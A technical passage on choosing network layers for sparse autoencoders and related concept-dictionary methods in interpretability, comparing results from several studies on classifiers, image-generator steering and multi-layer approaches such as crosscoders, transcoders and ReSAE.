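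3. Fit an encoder at each depth with the same budget, meaning the same number of activations, concepts and training steps. Use two sparsity targets at each depth, because a target that suits one layer may not suit another.
4. Compare the encoders on the chosen score. Refit at least one of them with a new random seed to see how much the score varies by chance.
5. Test the winner once, on data that played no part in the earlier steps.

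Step 5 is necessary because the best of several noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose that 24 layers all have a true accuracy of 80%, and that each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest-scoring layer will score about 84% on average, but only about 80% on new data. With only four layers, the highest score would average about 82%, so a shortlist reduces this bias as well as the computation.

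| Purpose | Where to start | Score to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a classifier's decision | The last layer before the output | Change in the network's own class score when concepts are absent |
| Detecting information | Middle to late layers | Accuracy of a rule that uses a few concepts |
| Steering outputs | No reliable default | Change in the generated outputs, and damage to everything else |
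| Discovering unknown concepts | Several depths | Number of distinct concepts whose descriptions pass tests |

### Explaining a classifier's decision

The last layer is a good place to start for a classifier because usually only a linear step follows it, which makes attribution more reliable. If its concepts are too merged for a person to understand, an earlier layer is worth trying.

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, compared layers of two text classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa. Their method assigns each word one of 400 codes. For each text, they found the word that most influenced the prediction and removed the direction of its code from the classification token's vector at the same layer. They then measured how often a probe, a small classifier trained on the original vectors, still gave the right label.

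| Model and task | Layer 4, before → after removal | Layer 8, before → after removal |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 53.7% → 70.7% | 87.8% → 5.8% |
| RoBERTa, toxic comments | 76.9% → 17.3% | 91.2% → 58.5% |
| RoBERTa, news topics | 40.9% → 35.8% | 72.8% → 9.7% |
| BERT, film reviews | 76.4% → 75.9% | 82.5% → 48.1% |
| BERT, toxic comments | 89.2% → 81.5% | 90.0% → 73.1% |
| BERT, news topics | 81.3% → 72.8% | 74.6% → 71.2% |

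Garg and colleagues conclude that the later codes are the most meaningful on every dataset. Removing codes at layer 8 lowered accuracy more in four of the six cases, but less for RoBERTa on toxic comments and BERT on news topics.

The test is also only indirect evidence about the classifiers' decisions. It uses a probe's output instead of the network's, so it doesn't show whether the later layers use the removed direction. The accuracy of 5.8% on film reviews, which have two classes, is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the removal moved most texts to the wrong side of the probe's boundary instead of erasing the label. The change in the network's own class score is a better measure of the effect on its decisions, with the reconstruction error kept as a separate term.

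### Detecting information

The same table is more useful for detection, because the accuracies before removal show how much label information the probe found at each depth. Accuracy was higher at layer 8 than at layer 4 in five of the six cases, by as much as 34 points for RoBERTa on film reviews. The exception was BERT on news topics, where it was almost 7 points lower. The best depth can therefore differ between tasks within the same model family.

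At layer 0, accuracy was at or near chance in all six cases, and Garg and colleagues infer that early layers contain few concepts relevant to the task. However, layer 0 is presumably the embedding layer, where the classification token has the same vector in every text, so a probe on that vector could only guess the label, even if the words in the text made it obvious. Researchers comparing depths should therefore test ordinary tokens as well before ruling out an early layer.

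Two scores at each layer help show whether a poor result comes from the network or the encoder. A linear classifier on the raw activations tests whether the layer holds the information in an easily readable form. A rule that uses only a few concepts tests whether the dictionary isolates that information. *Qwen-Scope*'s toxicity rules, which used at most ten concepts, worked best in middle-to-late layers. If the raw classifier does well at a layer where the few-concept rule fails, a larger dictionary may help more than a different layer.

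### Steering outputs

Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, compared layers for adding and removing objects in generated images. The generator, SDXL-Turbo, turns a text prompt into a picture using a U-Net, a network that shrinks a grid of activations, processes it at its smallest size and enlarges it again. Baker used existing TopK autoencoders for four blocks: the last shrinking block (down.2.1), the middle block (mid.0) and two enlarging blocks (up.0.0 and up.0.1).

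ESSI starts from a named object, such as a dog, and looks for the concepts that represent it:

1. Generate images of the object, and use a segmentation model to mark the positions that contain it.
2. Rank the concepts by how much larger their share of the total activity is on this object than on other objects.
3. Keep the smallest number of top concepts with which a linear classifier reaches 95% of the accuracy it has with all of them.
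4. To remove the object, weaken or reverse these concepts. To insert it, add their atoms at the positions of another object.

The removal score is the average of two numbers: the share of the object's images in which an image classifier no longer recognises it, and the classifier's accuracy on images of other objects. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. The insertion score is the change in the new object's class score divided by the average change for the 19 other objects. The table gives ESSI's averages over 20 objects.

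| Block | Removal, automatic strength | Removal, searched strength | Insertion, automatic strength | Insertion, searched strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.833 | 0.911 | 1.99 | 2.64 |
| mid.0 | 0.694 | 0.714 | 1.13 | 0.78 |
| up.0.0 | 0.800 | 0.846 | 1.17 | 1.26 |
| up.0.1 | 0.706 | 0.756 | 1.82 | 1.40 |

The automatic strength comes from a linear classifier on the block's activations. To find the searched strength, Baker generated images with seven removal strengths, kept the best strength and reused it for insertion.

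The block down.2.1 came first in every column. The next best was up.0.0 for removal and up.0.1 for insertion, so someone who had autoencoders only for those two blocks would need to know whether removal or insertion mattered more before choosing. The smallest block, mid.0, did worst at both, so being in the middle of a network isn't enough to make a layer good for steering.

The method for selecting concepts also affected the ranking. Baker tested two other methods that need little compute, adaptive thresholding and optimal sparse probing. With automatic strengths, both scored 0.836 for removal at up.0.0 and 0.830 at down.2.1. All the experiments used a single seed, so a gap of 0.006 is too small to show which block is better. ESSI's lead of 0.065 with searched strengths is more convincing.

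Baker describes the comparison as preliminary and does not propose a way to choose the layer. The scores for down.2.1 are also the paper's main results, so the same images were used to choose the block and to evaluate it. Step 5 of the procedure would avoid this.

An average over objects can hide large differences. At down.2.1 with automatic strengths, ESSI scored a perfect 1.0 for frogs and waterfalls but only 0.5 for the sea, the same as making no edit. Baker suggests that some concepts may be missing from some layers. The edit for the sea may also have been too weak, since a searched strength raised the score to 0.88. The score for humans was 0.51 with either automatic or searched strengths, so humans would be a better reason to try another block.

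An edit to one block should also be checked in the generated image, because later blocks and the text prompt can restore a removed object. For the same reason, steering in a language model should be evaluated on the text it generates.

Steering also depends on which concepts are chosen within a layer. Liu and colleagues used descriptions of each concept's inputs and outputs to judge which of 500 candidates at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B would steer well. Steering scores were 23.2% higher with this filter than without it, averaged over different numbers of candidates kept. A comparison of layers should therefore select concepts by the same rule at each layer, so that the effect of better selection isn't mistaken for the effect of a better layer.

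### Discovering unknown concepts

When the goal is to discover concepts, there is no target concept to score each layer against. A reasonable substitute is to sample concepts at random from each layer, describe them, and count the distinct ones whose descriptions pass tests on new inputs. Choosing only the most striking concepts would favour layers with a few impressive concepts and many obscure ones.

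Liu and colleagues came close to this when they tested 50 concepts from each of five layers. Layer 24, the deepest, had the highest pass rate after revision, but its lead of 16 points over the layers with the lowest pass rates is only about twice its standard error. This is weak evidence for the deepest layer because that gap is the largest of the ten between pairs of layers. The tests also don't measure whether the concepts were new or important.

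The layers differed more clearly in what they contained, from parts of words at layer 0 to meaning at layer 18. At layer 12, the descriptions could form a coherent account even though the concepts affected output tokens indirectly. Searching only one depth will probably miss whole kinds of concept, so it makes sense to divide the budget among an early, a middle and a late layer.

Describing concepts soon becomes the most compute-intensive step. Liu and colleagues' AI agent used about 758,000 tokens per concept, so describing a full dictionary of 16,000 concepts would take about 12 billion tokens for one layer. Describing a few dozen sampled concepts at each layer, then more at the most promising one, takes far fewer tokens.

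### The two paths of attribution

In a network of L layers split after layer l, the first part h has l layers and the second part g has L − l. A later split therefore shortens the path from a concept to the output and lengthens the path from the input to the concept by the same number of layers.

Where the network is split determines how much computation each test takes. If a 24-layer network is split after layer 20, each test that removes a concept runs four layers, while each test that masks a word runs 20. Splitting after layer 4 reverses these numbers.

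The effect on accuracy is less certain. Gradient methods treat the network as if it were linear near the current input, and a longer path has more non-linear steps where this approximation can fail. Suppose a linear approximation captures 95% of the effect at each layer, and that the losses multiply. After a split at layer 20, it would capture 0.95⁴, or 81%, of a concept's effect on the output, but only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the input's effect on the concept. A split at layer 12 gives 54% for both. Moving the split shifts error from one path to the other without changing the product of the two numbers. Real layers are less regular, partly because the residual stream carries much of the signal forwards unchanged.

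The evidence for the output side is fairly good. Fel and colleagues' theorems support it when g is linear, and later blocks did better in their attribution tests on ResNet50. Liu and colleagues' first descriptions of concepts' effects were also best at the deepest layer, although revising the descriptions removed most of the difference.

On the input side, their first descriptions were best at layer 0. This is consistent with concepts being harder to trace over a longer path, but it measures how easily the agent could describe a concept, not whether an attribution method found the right words. Deeper concepts may also be harder to describe because they are more abstract. That input-to-concept attribution becomes less accurate with depth is therefore an inference from the network's structure. A direct test would remove the highest-scoring words at each depth and measure whether the concept's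 strength falls more than it does after removing random words.

If only one of the two questions matters, it makes sense to shorten the path for that question. If both matter, one solution is to use gradients on the short path and masking or deletion on the long one, because masking and deletion do not rely on a linear approximation.

### Using several layers

Methods that use several layers avoid depending on a single split point, but most still require some choice of layers.

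| Approach | What it reconstructs | What the user must choose |
|---|---|---|
| One autoencoder per layer | Each layer separately | Which dictionary to use afterwards |
| One autoencoder per group of layers | Every layer in the group | The number of groups |
| Crosscoder | Several layers from one shared code | The set of layers |
| Transcoder | A later activation from an earlier one | Two places in the network |
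| Cross-layer discrete codes | A later layer, using one code per word | Two layers |
| ReSAE | What an earlier layer does not predict | The set of layers |

### One autoencoder per layer, or per group of layers

Fitting an autoencoder at every layer postpones the choice until all the results are in. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, calculate the size of one autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers. With 32 concepts per dimension, the encoder and decoder together have

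4,096 × (32 × 4,096) × 2 ≈ 1.07 billion weights.

The model has 32 layers, so encoders for all of them would have about 34 billion weights in total, more than four times as many as the model itself. Someone would also have to describe 32 lists of 131,072 concepts each, many of them near-duplicates.

Group-SAE fits one autoencoder to several similar layers. For each pair of layers, Ghilardi and colleagues measure the angle between a token's residual vectors at the two layers and average it over 10 million tokens. They scale the angle so that 0 means the same direction and 1 means the opposite direction. Each layer starts in its own group, and the method repeatedly merges the two closest groups. The distance between two groups is the largest distance between a layer in one and a layer in the other.

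To choose the number of groups, the method takes the largest distance between layers in each group and averages it over the groups. It uses the smallest number of groups for which this average is below 0.2. Suppose layers 1 and 2 are 0.10 apart, layers 2 and 3 are 0.15 apart, and layers 1 and 3 are 0.22 apart. The method first merges layers 1 and 2. Layer 3 is alone in its group, so its distance is 0 and the average is (0.10 + 0)/2 = 0.05. Merging all three layers would raise the average to 0.22, so the method keeps two groups.

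They tested this on three Pythia models, giving the last layer its own autoencoder because its errors followed a different pattern. Grouping saved 42.5% of the computation for the smallest model and about 53% for the other two, but the share of unexplained variance rose by about 0.015, and the increase in the language model's loss grew by about 0.6 percentage points. Computation fell proportionally less than the number of autoencoders because recording the activations takes the same computation with or without grouping.

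The same amount of computation could instead train a smaller autoencoder at every layer. The table compares the options by how much their reconstructions increased the language model's loss.

| Approach, with equal computation | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups chosen by angle | 6.0% | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| Evenly spaced groups | 5.4% | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| A smaller autoencoder per layer | 7.4% | 7.1% | 8.1% |

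Grouping layers worked better than shrinking the autoencoders on all three models. The method of grouping mattered much less. Evenly spaced groups did better than groups chosen by angle on the smallest model and were within 0.2 points of them on the other two, although grouping by angle always left less variance unexplained.

Reconstruction is worse for larger groups of layers. It was worst with one dictionary for all the grouped layers, in line with the losses Lawson and colleagues found for a dictionary shared by every layer. In automatic tests, the concepts of the chosen groups were about as easy to describe as those of separate autoencoders. These tests covered only 64 concepts per autoencoder, and all the models were from one family.

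### Crosscoders and transcoders

A shared dictionary uses the same atom at every layer, so it misses a concept whose direction changes. Crosscoders, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, allow a different atom at each layer. In a common form, the encoder combines activations from n layers into one code, and each layer has its own decoder:

z = σ(W1·a1 + … + Wn·an + c), and âj = Vj·z + bj.

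If a concept points along (1, 0) at layer 3 and (0.8, 0.6) at layer 9, a crosscoder can represent it as one concept with two atoms, while a single shared dictionary would need two concepts.

Fitting one crosscoder to several layers mainly saves labelling, because it produces one list of concepts instead of one per layer. A crosscoder with k concepts for n layers still has about as many weights as n separate autoencoders with k concepts each, and it needs the activations of all n layers for each token at once. Ghilardi and colleagues found that a concept learned from a group of layers was typically strongest at one layer and weaker in the neighbouring ones, as Lindsey and colleagues had reported for crosscoders.

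The drawback for attribution is that f(x) = g(h(x)) no longer splits the network at a single layer. A concept affects the output through several decoders, and its strength may depend on layers after the one being edited. The crosscoders in Gemma Scope 2 avoid the second problem because each concept has its encoder at a single layer.

A transcoder predicts the activation at one place in the network from the activation at another, often an MLP's output from its input, so it describes what the network computes between them. In the two-atom example, suppose the target is y = a1 + 0.5·a2. A single transcoder concept with weights (1, 0.5) predicts y perfectly whenever y is positive. Training does not push the transcoder to separate v1 from v2, because both raise y. Transcoders are useful for studying a computation, but they may miss distinctions in the input that do not affect the target.

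Garg and colleagues compared an ordinary autoencoder with a transcoder-like one that predicts a later layer, using the same kind of removal test as before. They tested six cases on BERT and RoBERTa. Removing the transcoder-like autoencoder's concepts lowered accuracy much more in one case (44% against 11% for BERT on film reviews) and somewhat more in another. Removing the ordinary autoencoder's concepts had a larger effect in three cases, and neither removal had any effect in the last. On Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5-3B, neither removal lowered accuracy by more than 2%. Predicting a later layer therefore had no consistent benefit here. The transcoder-like autoencoder spans four layers, but most transcoders span a single MLP, so the result may not apply to them.

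### Discrete codes between two layers

CLVQ-VAE, the main method of Garg and colleagues, represents each word with a single learned vector instead of a sparse code. An encoder makes a limited change to the word's vector at the earlier layer, then assigns it to a nearby vector from a learned set of 400. During training, the method chooses at random among the five nearest, favouring closer ones, so that more of the 400 stay in use. A decoder with six transformer layers then reconstructs the later layer from the sequence of chosen vectors.

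One choice per word is easy to display, but, like k-means, it could not return the code (1, 2), and its strengths have no useful derivative.

In the removal test, CLVQ-VAE had the largest effect in 5 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and hierarchical clustering in 3. The test may favour both methods over autoencoders. A code or cluster centre resembles a whole activation, including the part that all activations share, whereas an autoencoder's atom is only one piece of an activation. Removing the direction of a whole activation should therefore have a larger effect. As a partial control, Garg and colleagues removed a different code that was in use elsewhere, which had a smaller effect in 8 of 9 cases.

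They also showed 14 people word clouds for the codes behind 19 film-review predictions. People guessed the model's prediction correctly 78% of the time from the word clouds alone, compared with 54% for clustering. The gap is encouraging, but the study covered few sentences and did not include autoencoders.

The method needs a separate model for each pair of layers, and its decoder's computation grows with the square of the text's length. The decoder also receives information from the encoder that bypasses the discrete codes, so the reconstruction can be good even if the codes miss something. Without this extra information, the codes had smaller effects in seven of nine cases and larger effects in the other two.

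### Encoding what an earlier layer does not predict

Because the residual stream carries information forwards, separate autoencoders learn many of the same concepts again at each layer. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, remove the predictable part first. For an earlier activation a and a later one a′, they fit a matrix B and a vector c so that Ba + c is close to a′. They then fit the later autoencoder to the remainder,

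r = a′ − (Ba + c).

To reconstruct a′, they apply the same map to the earlier reconstruction and add the reconstructed remainder.

In the two-atom example, suppose the earlier activation is (1, 0), which contains only concept 1, and the later one is (2.2, 1.6). If the map leaves vectors unchanged, the remainder is (1.2, 1.6), or 2·v2, so the later encoder has to represent only the new concept, concept 2. Concept 1 is still present in the network but absent from the later code, so an inactive ReSAE concept doesn't necessarily mean the network has lost that information.

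Poduval and colleagues fitted dictionaries of 65,536 concepts to four layers of Pythia 1.4B and to three sets of evenly spaced layers in Gemma 2 9B. They compared these dictionaries with ordinary autoencoders at the same layers.

| Test | Ordinary autoencoders | ReSAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, Pythia | 82–90% | 78–86% |
| Increase in loss with all chosen layers replaced in one run, Gemma | 1.59–2.37 | 0.74–1.09 |
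| Classification accuracy with one concept, Gemma | 78.6% | 84.0% |
| Classification accuracy with five concepts, Gemma | 86.5% | 90.1% |

When reconstructions replaced several layers of Gemma in the same run, ReSAEs preserved the model's predictions better than ordinary autoencoders, though they explained less variance. They still increased the loss by 0.74, which roughly doubles the model's perplexity. The smallest increase for ordinary autoencoders multiplies it by almost five. On Pythia, ReSAEs did better in this test only with 160 or 320 active concepts. Ordinary autoencoders did better with the sparsest codes, perhaps because a very sparse code doesn't have room for everything that the ReSAE's map fails to predict.

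The effects of replacing several layers were also easier to predict with ReSAEs. Suppose replacing either of two layers alone raises the loss by 0.3, but replacing both raises it by 0.4. The interaction is then 0.4 − (0.3 + 0.3) = −0.2. On Pythia, ordinary autoencoders had large negative interactions, especially with sparse codes, while those of ReSAEs were much closer to zero with 80 or more active concepts. A negative interaction means that the combined damage is smaller than the sum of the separate damages, which isn't harmful in itself but makes tests of single layers a poor guide to editing several.

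ReSAEs did worse than ordinary autoencoders at removing misleading correlations. The test switches off concepts linked to an irrelevant attribute and checks whether a classifier then relies less on that attribute without losing the information it needs. On Pythia, with 160 active concepts and concepts switched off at all four layers, ReSAEs scored −0.124 and ordinary autoencoders −0.013. Switching off a ReSAE's concepts can apparently also remove information that the classifier needs.

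The extra maps add little storage at this scale. For Gemma 2 9B, whose activations have 3,584 numbers, each map has about 13 million weights, compared with 470 million for one autoencoder. Poduval and colleagues still warn that full maps could require substantial resources for wider models or many layers. They also leave open how to choose the set of layers for a given task.

Their experiments compare two ways of encoding the same set of layers, so they do not show that several layers are better than the best single one. To test that, a user can give both options the same total number of concepts and the same training computation, then compare them on held-out data. If the set of layers does no better, the single layer is the better choice because it is easier to explain.
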